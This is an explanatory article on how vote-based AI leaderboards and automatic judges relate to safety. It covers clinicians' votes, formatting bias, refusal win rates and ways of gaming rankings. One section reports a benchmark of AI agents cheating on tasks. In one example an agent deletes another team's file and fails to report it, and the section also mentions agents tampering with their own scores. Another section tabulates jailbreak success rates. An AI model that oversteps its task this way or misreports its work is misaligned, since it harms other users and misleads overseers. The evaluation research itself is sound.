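Votes record which answer visitors prefer, even after an analyst sorts the prompts into groups. Suppose model B refuses 90% of harmful requests and model A refuses 60%. When one model refuses and the other helps, visitors choose the helpful answer 80% of the time. When both refuse or both help, the votes split evenly. B then wins only 41% of the votes on harmful requests, although it is safer. If visitors chose the refusal 80% of the time instead, B would win 59%. Both rankings correctly describe what visitors prefer, and more votes would only make them more precise.

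To find out whether votes track safety, researchers need a separate judgement of the same answers.

### The clinicians' study

For *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected votes and safety ratings from the same people. At least 736 clinicians from more than 28 countries compared anonymous answers to medical prompts and cast 26,804 votes on 13 models. They also rated answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. The researchers count a rating of −1 (notable problems that could mislead) or −2 (a severe failure, such as dangerous content) as a failure.

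Their main table covers 12 of the models. These are the three that clinicians preferred most and the three they preferred least:

| Model | Bradley–Terry score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
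| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% |

Elhassan and colleagues conclude that clinicians' preferences are a poor proxy for safety. The scores imply that clinicians would choose GPT-OSS over the plain Llama model 79% of the time, yet GPT-OSS failed on harmlessness more than twice as often. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.5 Flash were almost tied on preference, with an expected win rate of 52%, but their failure rates differed by 10.8 percentage points.

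### Different cases for different models

Each specialty chose which models to test, so the models didn't all answer the same cases. Elhassan and colleagues warn against using the table to compare them directly. Only five of the 12 models had to interpret electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity), and those five have the highest rates of accuracy failures, between 26% and 42%.

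Failure rates varied widely between specialties. On harmlessness, 31.2% of answers failed in pathology and 1.4% in reproductive health. If two equally safe models with these failure rates answered only these two kinds of case, and pathology made up about 56% of one model's cases and 19% of the other's, they would fail about 18% and 7% of the time overall. Unequal mixes of cases, the cause of Simpson's paradox, could therefore explain the whole gap between GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

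The paper also reports harmlessness failure rates of 22% for short cases and 37% for long ones. Both are higher than the rate of any model in the table, so they probably come from a different set of ratings.

The paper also reports a correlation of −0.61 between preference and harmlessness failures, but doesn't make clear whether the researchers measured preference with scores or rank numbers. If they used scores, preferred models failed less often, which would undermine the headline claim. If they used rank numbers, with 1 for the most preferred model, preferred models failed more often.

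The paper reports a rank correlation of −0.64 between score and failure rate, but the 12 models in the table give only about −0.06. The missing thirteenth model can't explain the difference, because adding it, wherever it ranked, could not raise the table's correlation above 0.5 in size.

The table shows no clear relation between preference and harm, but it doesn't rule one out, because with 12 models the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.61 to +0.53. Among the seven models that had no ECGs to interpret, the correlation is +0.22, which is far too uncertain to establish even the sign.

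### Votes and ratings on the same two answers

Comparing a clinician's vote with the same clinician's ratings of the two answers avoids the problem of unequal cases. Elhassan and colleagues could do this for 5,168 votes, about a fifth of the total. Clinicians chose the answer they had rated as more harmful in only 4.0% of these votes. In 46.0%, they chose an answer they had rated as at least as harmful as the other.

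Clinicians chose the answer rated less harmful in 54.0% of votes and the one rated more harmful in 4.0%. The two answers had equal harmlessness ratings in the other 42.0%. When the harmlessness ratings differed, clinicians chose the less harmful answer 93% of the time, and when the accuracy ratings differed, they chose the more accurate answer 97% of the time.

These votes rarely contradict the safety ratings, but they can still produce a ranking that does. Here is an invented set of 100 votes with the same two rates as the study:

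| Harmlessness ratings | Votes for A | Votes for B | All votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| B less harmful | 2 | 33 | 35 |
| Equal | 34 | 8 | 42 |
| A less harmful | 21 | 2 | 23 |
| Total | 57 | 43 | 100 |

Clinicians chose an answer that was no less harmful than the alternative in 46 votes, including four in which it was more harmful. Model B gave the less harmful answer in 35 votes and model A in 23, but A won overall because clinicians preferred it when the two answers were rated equally harmful.

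The 93% agreement probably overstates how well votes measure harmlessness, because a clinician who likes an answer may rate it higher on everything, including harmlessness. Votes also don't reflect how much more harmful one answer was than the other.

Elhassan and colleagues also tried to predict the votes from the ratings. Harmlessness and accuracy reduced the loss by 55% compared with a coin flip. The "surface" features (length, clarity and completeness) reduced it by 59%, and all the features together by 73%. The researchers emphasise that the surface features did slightly better than the safety ratings. But the two sets overlap heavily, since adding the surface features to the safety ratings reduced the loss by only another 18 percentage points. Completeness is also partly a safety feature, because an answer that leaves out a warning sign is both less complete and more dangerous.

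They propose reversing any vote in which the clinician rated the rejected answer higher on harmlessness or accuracy, then refitting the scores. They report that this changed the order of the models, although some of the changes may come from the unequal cases. Based on the rates for the 5,168 votes, this remedy would reverse at most about 6% of them. It does not change votes between equally rated answers. In the invented example, it would reverse two votes in each direction, and A would still win by 57 to 43.

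### Correct answers that lose

Visitors to a public arena usually know less about a question than a specialist. Jung and colleagues tested how well Arena's voters recognise a correct answer to a maths problem. They used 2,143 problems that had a definite solution and for which their two AI judges agreed on whether each of the two answers was correct. In 23% of these, exactly one answer was correct, and voters chose it 74% of the time. When both answers were correct, voters still picked a winner 56% of the time.

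Voters' errors can hide a large difference in reliability between two models. Suppose model A gives the correct drug dose 95% of the time and model B 85%, with independent errors, and voters choose a correct answer over a wrong one 74% of the time. If votes split evenly when both answers are right or both are wrong, A wins only 52.4% overall, although B makes three times as many mistakes. B would draw level by winning 53% of those evenly split comparisons, and a slightly more attractive layout might be enough to do that.

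### Bold text and length

In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) measured how votes vary with layout on Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, using 137,293 French-language votes with a clear winner. They added the differences in presentation between the two answers to the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula, so that a model's general strength wouldn't count as an effect of its style.

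An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its opponent had 19% higher odds of winning when the researchers accounted only for formatting. The figure fell to 11% when they also accounted for length, vocabulary and sentence structure. In that fuller analysis, a longer answer had 8% higher odds per standard deviation. Extra length raised the odds by 45% among short answers but by only 6% among long ones.

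They analysed bold text, but not length, separately by topic. The last column below converts the odds into a win rate between two otherwise evenly matched answers.

| Topic | Higher odds with more bold text | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Politics and government | 64% | 62% |
| Law and justice | 44% | 59% |
| Health and medicine | 36% | 58% |
| All topics | 22% | 55% |
| Education | 15% | 53% |

Bold text was associated with more wins in all 14 topics tested. The ranking of topics by the strength of this association is less certain, because the estimates for smaller topics have wide margins of error and three are compatible with no effect.

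If the estimated differences between topics are real, formatting alone could reverse a ranking. By these estimates, one standard deviation more bold text adds about 53 Arena points on health prompts and 24 on education prompts. A model that used that much more bold text than a rival would outrank it on health but not on education, if the rival were otherwise 40 points better on both. An analyst might then wrongly conclude that the first model was better at medicine.

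When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the ranking for all the features they measured, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places. GPT-OSS 120B, the clinicians' favourite, fell 48 places. This is weak evidence that its presentation also helped it with the clinicians, but the voters and prompts were different.

An adjusted ranking isn't necessarily better, because clear structure can be part of a good answer and strong models may use more of it. For 38 models, Zilinskas and colleagues compared their rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarises results on benchmarks that don't use votes. The rank correlation was 0.72 before the full adjustment and 0.64 after, a difference that could be due to chance. They recommend publishing both rankings, and showing voters the same content with and without formatting to measure its effect directly. The adjusted ranking would also need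 to be compared with safety ratings before anyone could treat it as a better guide to safety.

### How voters treat refusals

A good vote-based ranking would place a model higher for refusing harmful requests and lower for refusing harmless ones. If voters dislike both kinds of refusal equally, their votes measure the model's willingness to answer.

The clinicians' study offers some evidence on refusals of legitimate questions. Elhassan and colleagues used text-matching rules to find refusals and referrals to more urgent care. Together these features reduced the loss by only 0.02%, partly because the rules classed only about 1.5% of answers as refusals. But the reduction would have been larger if refusals had nearly always lost. If 3% of comparisons were between a refusal and an ordinary answer, for example, a 0.02% reduction would mean that refusals won or lost by no more than about 55 to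 45.

Clinicians therefore seem not to have had a strong bias against refusals, provided that the rules identified refusals correctly. This is weak evidence about harmful requests, because the prompts were medical questions, not requests for help with a poisoning. Clinicians may also judge caution differently from the people who type harmful requests into a public arena.

Jung and colleagues found 22 refusals among 2,316 answers to prompts about political and historical disputes, 17 of them on political or historical issues in China. Even if every refusal had been compared with an ordinary answer, a win rate based on 22 votes would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. They had more data on answers that took a side. These won 54% of 81 votes against answers that presented several views, with a 95% interval from 44% to 65%, so voters showed no clear preference for neutrality.

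The instructions to raters can also matter a lot. In the 2023 experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the scoring model trained on helpfulness votes gave harmful replies the higher score far more often than the one trained on harmlessness votes. Arena's visitors choose the "better" answer, so each of them decides how much safety should count.

An arena could record which answers are refusals and report their win rate separately for harmful and harmless requests. If refusals won 70% of the time on harmful requests and 10% on harmless ones, the votes would reward models for telling the two apart. If refusals won 20% of the time on both, a separate ranking for harmful requests would put the models that comply most often near the top.

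### Automatic judges

Many safety benchmarks use a language model instead of voters to decide whether an answer is harmful. This lets the benchmark's makers define harm, but the wording of the judge's instructions also affects the result.

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, used 12 different prompts to have one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, assess six models' answers to the 400 requests in HarmBench. All 12 defined harm in the same way. Half asked the judge to check an answer claim by claim, and half asked for a single overall verdict. Half of each group also gave the judge the persona of a safety expert. Zhang wrote three versions of each of the four combinations.

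The judge classified between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers as harmful, depending on the prompt. Even among prompts with the same structure and persona choice, the rate differed by up to 20.1 percentage points.

The ranking changed much less, because strict prompts raised several models' rates together. Zhang measured agreement between two prompts' rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs in the same order under both prompts minus the share in opposite orders. Tau averaged 0.89. Six models make 15 pairs, so on average slightly less than one pair changed order between two prompts. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate of harmful answers under every prompt.

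Most of the disagreement was about models in the middle of the ranking. Zhang resampled the HarmBench requests 1,000 times and checked whether any two prompts put a pair of models in opposite orders. The order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed in 84% of the samples, and that of Kimi K2.5 and Sonnet in 68%. These figures overstate the ranking's instability, because a sample counts as a reversal even if only one of the 12 prompts differs from the rest. On the full set of requests, Sonnet looked safer than Kimi under only one prompt, by 0.6 percentage points.

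The effect of wording also depended heavily on the kind of request. For copyright requests, the share of harmful answers changed by 39.6 percentage points between the most lenient and the strictest prompt, compared with 5.4 points for misinformation, 4.3 for chemical and biological harm, 3.5 for cybercrime and zero for harassment. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, so ranking models on them separately would probably make the ranking on the other requests steadier. In the HELM audit, a model's copyright results also poorly predicted its results on other harms, which is another reason to separate them.

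Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment can't show which prompt was most accurate. The judge was also one of the six models under test, and it may have been more lenient or stricter with its own answers. In a second experiment that divided the prompts among three judge models, the average tau fell to 0.74, though some of that fall may be due to differences in the prompts' wording.

### Counting what agents do

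Testers can check what an AI agent actually did. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one example, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. A user who saw only that the space was free might well have voted for this agent.

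A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score of the 20 models, at 0.8%. Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%.

These averages limit how often the order of the models could change between scenarios, though they don't show whether it does. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Astra differ by 62 percentage points on average, which adds up to 1,550 points over the 25 scenarios. A single scenario can contribute at most 100 points, so Flash must have cheated more than Astra in at least 16 scenarios, and their order could be reversed in at most nine.

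The true number is probably much smaller. Astra's cheating rates add up to only 20 points over the 25 scenarios, so it probably never cheated in most of them, and no model can beat a rate of zero. When two models have similar averages, such as cheating in about a third of runs, the averages set almost no limit on that number. One model could tamper with its own score more often, while the other more often deletes someone else's files.

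Gray Swan also publishes tests of how well models resist jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. The first two columns show the chance that one attempt succeeds.

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

These three models rank in the same order on all three tests. The two GPT models are less than one percentage point apart each time, so their order is less certain than Gemini 4 Neon's third place.

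## Choosing a model when the rankings disagree

Rankings for different groups of prompts can disagree even when each is accurate. Suppose again that model A beats model B on 55% of everyday prompts but only 30% of safety-relevant ones. Someone who can deploy only one model has to decide how much weight to give each group, and different reasonable weightings favor different models.

### Rules for choosing between A and B

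Take a company that expects 10% of its prompts to be safety-relevant. Its testers have also checked both models' answers and counted the unacceptable ones:

| Kind of prompt | A's win rate against B | A's unacceptable answers | B's unacceptable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 55% | 4% | 6% |
| Safety-relevant | 30% | 3% | 1% |

The better model depends on the rule:

| Rule | A | B | Better model |
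|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on the company's mix | 52.5% | 47.5% | A |
| Unacceptable answers on the company's mix | 3.9% | 5.5% | A |
| Cost per 100 prompts, if a safety mistake costs 20 times as much as an everyday one | 9.6 | 7.4 | B |
| At most 2% unacceptable answers on safety-relevant prompts | 3% | 1% | B |
| Win rate in the worst group | 30% | 45% | B |
| Unacceptable answers in the worst group | 4% | 6% | A |

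Weighting each group by its share of the company's prompts, as in poststratification, favours A because 90% of the prompts are everyday ones. But this treats a wrong drug dose and a clumsy poem as equally bad. The company can instead multiply each group's share by its rate of unacceptable answers and by the harm a mistake does, then add up the groups. It doesn't need an exact figure for harm, because B comes out ahead whenever a safety mistake does more than nine times as much harm as an everyday one. If it does 20 times as much, the comparison comes out as if 69% of the prompts were safety-relevant and all mistakes counted equally.

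A minimum safety standard suits harms that no amount of everyday quality could make up for. The company first rules out any model with more than 2% unacceptable answers on safety-relevant prompts, then picks the best of the rest on everyday prompts. The result can depend heavily on the limit, since A would win if it were 5%. Testers would also need many prompts to show that a model meets the limit. B's true rate is 1%, but they would need about 1,000 safety-relevant prompts to have an 80% chance of showing that it is below 2%. With 150 prompts, B would have to give no unacceptable answers, which would happen only 22% of the time.

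The worst-group rule favors B if groups are scored by win rate, but the other model if they are scored by mistakes. B's win rate never falls below 45% in any group, but both models make most of their mistakes on everyday prompts, and B makes more of them there. The rule therefore needs a common scale of harm before it can compare groups.

Jung and colleagues built an interface in which users select and weight prompt categories from the 2025 Arena votes and watch the ranking change. They asked ten practitioners to use it to choose among ten models. One had thought Claude Opus was the best model but found that Gemini Pro did better on the categories that mattered for the task. Another ignored Kimi's 100% win rate in mathematics education because it came from a small sample. A third gave little weight to MiniMax's trouble with comparing decimals, reasoning that students could do that themselves.

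These are sensible judgements, but a user who sees the ranking change could keep adjusting the weights until a favourite comes first. Jung and colleagues warn that user-defined weights can reflect narrow goals or an organisation's biases. Users can guard against this by writing down their weights before they look at the ranking.

### Worst groups and small groups

Judging models by their worst group of prompts protects the people who send those prompts, but the lowest of several noisy win rates is usually below the true rate for that group. Suppose a model has a true win rate of 50% in each of ten groups. With 400 votes per group, its worst observed win rate would average about 46%. An equally good model with 40 votes per group would average about 38%, so the rule would usually favour the model with more votes. With 100 groups of 40 votes, the average would fall to about 30%. When several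 models have equally few votes, the rule favours those that were lucky in their smallest groups.

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) describes the same problem in tests of fairness. Common measures of performance gaps exaggerate differences between groups, especially when some groups are small, and can show a gap even if a model performs identically for everyone. The paper also warns against dropping small groups, since this can exclude people who are already marginalised. On a leaderboard, dropping small groups could exclude the safety-relevant prompts. Shrinking the group results before picking the lowest removes much of the noise but may hide a real weakness, so the better solution is to collect more data on the groups that matter most.

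### Robust lotteries

In February 2026, Khalaf and colleagues proposed choosing a mixture of models, or *lottery*, which gives each model a probability of being drawn to answer. A *maximal lottery* wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against any single model or any other lottery. One always exists, even if the models beat each other in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. If one model beats every other, the maximal lottery always uses that model.

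A maximal lottery fitted to pooled votes can still do badly in one group. A *robust* lottery p has the highest possible value of

min over prompt mixes w and opponents q of Pr(p beats q on mix w).

The analyst chooses ρ, the largest share of the current mix that may shift between groups. A value of 0 allows only the current mix, and 1 allows any mix. The guaranteed win rate can't exceed 50%, because the opponent could be the same lottery.

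If any mix of prompts is possible, the best lottery uses A 20% of the time and B 80%. Its win rate is at least 46%, compared with minimums of 45% for always using B and 30% for always using A. That is only one percentage point better than B, and it sends one in five safety-relevant prompts to A. A router that could recognise the kind of prompt would do better by sending everyday prompts to A and safety-relevant ones to B.

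Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on Arena votes in four language groups. The ordinary maximal lottery always used Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one divided its choices among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. The robust lottery raised win rates in the weakest groups and overfitted less. Its win rate was about two percentage points lower on new votes than on the votes used for fitting, compared with about six points lower for the ordinary lottery.

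The guarantee covers only the groups the analyst has defined. It also assumes that the win rates within each group are known, and that two models are evenly matched in any group with no votes between them. Khalaf and colleagues give a formula for the ρ that allows for sampling error in the groups' shares. With four groups and 100,000 votes, this ρ is only about 0.015, so a much larger value reflects a judgement about how the prompt mix might change. The guarantee concerns votes, so it doesn't limit how often the chosen models give harmful answers.

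### Pluralistic leaderboards

In January 2026, Haghtalab and colleagues proposed keeping a single ranking but designing it so that a reader who tries the top few models should find a suitable one. A list of k models is *locally stable* if, for every model left out, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to everything on the list.

In the earlier example with six models, the Bradley–Terry top three is a, b and c, but the 40% of users who rank the models in reverse order prefer f to all three. This share exceeds one third, so the list is unstable. A top three that includes both a and f is stable.

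Their method builds a list in rounds, each looking for models that suit users dissatisfied with the earlier choices. The proven guarantee is much weaker than local stability. For a single list, it only limits the share of dissatisfied users to about 16/k, which is no limit when k is 16 or less. For a full ranking, the 16 becomes at least 64.

The method did much better in simulations. It decides which models each user should compare next, so Haghtalab and colleagues couldn't run it on a fixed archive of votes. They took 20 leading Arena models, fitted a ranking for each of the 20 largest prompt categories, and generated users whose preferences varied around those rankings. When users in the same category mostly agreed, the Bradley–Terry top four and top five were unstable. With moderate disagreement, only the top five was unstable, and with strong disagreement, every list was stable. The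 new rankings were stable at every length in all three cases.

The theory assumes that each user has a fixed order of preference and always votes by it. It also needs more comparisons per user as the list gets longer, but visitors in Arena's early data cast fewer than three votes each on average. Small groups get little protection near the top of the list. If 3% of users care only about safety, even a perfectly stable list can fail to reflect their preferences until it has 34 models.

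### Portfolios of rankings

Moondra and colleagues propose a *portfolio*, a small set of rankings to use together. A ranking covers a vote if it gave the winner at least a chosen probability of winning. At a threshold of 65%, their portfolio of five rankings covers over 96% of votes, while the overall ranking covers 21%. They built it from 389 candidates by repeatedly adding the ranking that covered the most votes not yet covered. In theory, this method guarantees a portfolio not much larger than the smallest possible one.

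The 21% isn't strong evidence against the overall ranking. On Arena's scale, a model has a predicted 65% chance of winning only if it leads its opponent by about 108 points. Arena tends to pair models of similar strength, so even a perfectly accurate ranking would leave many votes uncovered.

The 96% is also hard to use, because it includes every vote that any of the five rankings covers. A reader has to pick one ranking before knowing which answer will be better, and the 96% doesn't show how often that choice would be right.

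They also built a portfolio of six models that covers twice as many votes as the top six in the overall ranking. But each vote compares only two models, so they had to guess the voter's opinion of the others from the rankings that predicted that vote well. A more convincing test would assign rankings in advance by the prompt's language or task, then measure how well they predict new votes.

### Changing the prompt mix

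All these methods depend on the prompts people submit, and anyone can submit prompts to a public arena. Suppose 10,000 votes between A and B include 300 on safety-relevant prompts. If another 2,125 votes on such prompts split the same way as the first 300, B would draw level with A. All of those votes could be honest, whether the extra prompts came from a surge of interest in safety or from a supporter of B.

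In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on an archive of more than 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. They added up to 10,000 votes from languages that favoured a particular model, without touching the live site. The largest rise was 15 places, from 33rd to 18th. When they grouped prompts by features such as creativity and mathematics, the largest rise was 14 places.

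The experiment may overstate the effect of new votes. The added votes were copies of existing ones, and a language needed only 20 votes to qualify. A model could have done well in such a small group by luck, and copying the votes would make that luck look like consistent strength. Fleisig and colleagues also found that the number of added votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, so Arena's main ranking should be much harder to move than a ranking for a small category.

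### Advertising the best category or variant

Developers can also benefit from separate rankings without influencing any votes, by advertising only the category in which their model did best. If ten models are equally good at everything, each has a 57% chance of coming first in at least one of eight independent categories. With 53 categories, as in Jung and colleagues' analysis, the chance is over 99%. These chances would be somewhat lower if the categories overlapped, because they would share votes.

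*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) shows how selective reporting can make a bad method look good. Its example is a deliberately useless method for classifying sequences of measurements, which deletes the first quarter of every sequence and then applies a standard technique. The method beat the standard technique alone on all twenty datasets that the researchers chose to report, although results on the full archive confirmed that it was a bad idea. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (2024) found that choosing datasets selectively can distort a method's apparent performance even as the number of reported datasets grows.

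It is unclear how common this is among AI developers. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) argues that the pursuit of record scores has made benchmarks vulnerable to selective reporting. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the team behind its Llama 4 models used "different models for different benchmarks". But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found no statistically significant evidence of tuning or strategic reporting in benchmarks for which leading developers publish scores. That is some reassurance about whole benchmarks, but the paper didn't test whether developers advertise their best categories.

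Private testing also lets developers try several variants of a model and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, written partly by staff of Cohere, which competes on Arena, counted 27 private variants from Meta on the site before the release of Llama 4 in 2025. Even if the variants were identical, the best score would be too high on average. With 27 of them and a margin of error of 20 points on each score, luck alone would add about 20 points.

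The researchers tried this on the live site. Two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The margins of error were about 20 points for the copies and slightly larger for the two versions, so these gaps could be due to chance, which is why picking the higher score misleads. The researchers also simulated the gain from private testing, but the paper's figures conflict. The summary gives about 100 points from ten variants, while the detailed account gives about 50 from twenty.

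Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, prove that publicly entering extra copies of a model can help its developer even if votes follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, because each copy is another chance to rank first. They assume that developers value first place on any of several lists, such as those for open-weight or low-cost models. Separate rankings for prompt groups would add lists to win.

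Under their remedy, developers rank their own models. If the votes put any of those models in a different order, the models involved all receive the lowest of their scores. Suppose Cohere had to rank its two identical copies before seeing any votes. The luckier copy would keep its 1,069 points if Cohere had put it first; otherwise both would get 1,052. Since Cohere couldn't know which copy would be lucky, its top score would average 1,060.5, the average of the two scores. For rankings by prompt group, developers might need to submit a separate order for each group, because a variant that is worse at coding may really be better at medicine.

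### Fixed weights, full reports and hidden prompts

A leaderboard's operators can remove much of this freedom by announcing the groups and weights before they collect votes. With fixed weights, extra prompts from one group make that group's estimate more precise but don't increase its influence on the total. Fleisig and colleagues suggest weighting groups equally. This would stop a large group from dominating, but a group of 100 votes would count as much as one of 100,000, so noise in small groups would matter more. Weights based on expected use and the harm mistakes would cause seem better. Even with these weights, the mix of prompts within a group could shift, for example if one kind of question filled up the medical group.

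Publishing every group's result, with its number of votes and margin of error, makes selective advertising easier to spot. Publishing every variant's score helps in the same way. *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommends that Arena permanently publish the score of every variant a developer submits, and suggests a limit of three private variants at a time.

Developers can also train their models on the kinds of prompt that a leaderboard uses. The same researchers fine-tuned a model with different amounts of Arena data. As the share of that data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test built from similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it gained little on other tasks. Keeping prompts secret makes such training harder, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the prompts are in the right groups, so an independent auditor would need access to them.

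### The case for one aggregate ranking

Luck can inflate the top score even when the prompts are hidden. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied this "winner's curse", which arises because the top-ranked model is often both good and lucky. To estimate the effect, they ranked the models on many smaller random samples of a benchmark's tasks. They measured how far each winner's score on the sample exceeded its score on the full benchmark, then scaled the result to the full benchmark's size.

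Across 14 benchmarks, the top model's score was too high by an estimated 0.09 to 3.86 percentage points. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software tasks, two of the 173 models tied for first at 79.2%, and the correction lowered both to 78.3%. The record there rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.9-point correction. To check the method, the researchers picked winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73.

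This supports keeping an aggregate ranking, because the excess grows as the number of tasks shrinks. If the leading models were equally close in every group, a group with a tenth of the tasks would have about three times the excess, or 2.8 points instead of 0.9. A table of group winners would therefore contain many inflated scores. Pooling all the tasks reduces this inflation and loses little accuracy for groups whose order closely matches the overall one, as applied engineering and home maintenance did in Jung and colleagues' analysis.

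An aggregate ranking is also simpler to use. It is a reasonable default for the many readers who don't know what mix of prompts they will have or don't have time to choose weights. It also gives developers fewer results to quote selectively, although they can still choose which leaderboard to quote and which model variant to enter.

The main weakness of using an aggregate score to judge safety is that rare prompts can have almost no effect on it. A leaderboard could keep one aggregate ranking with fixed weights and add a single safety requirement, tested on enough prompts to be reliable. That would preserve most of the precision and simplicity of one ranking. If the requirement allowed at most 2% unacceptable answers, the company in the example would deploy B even though A ranks first.
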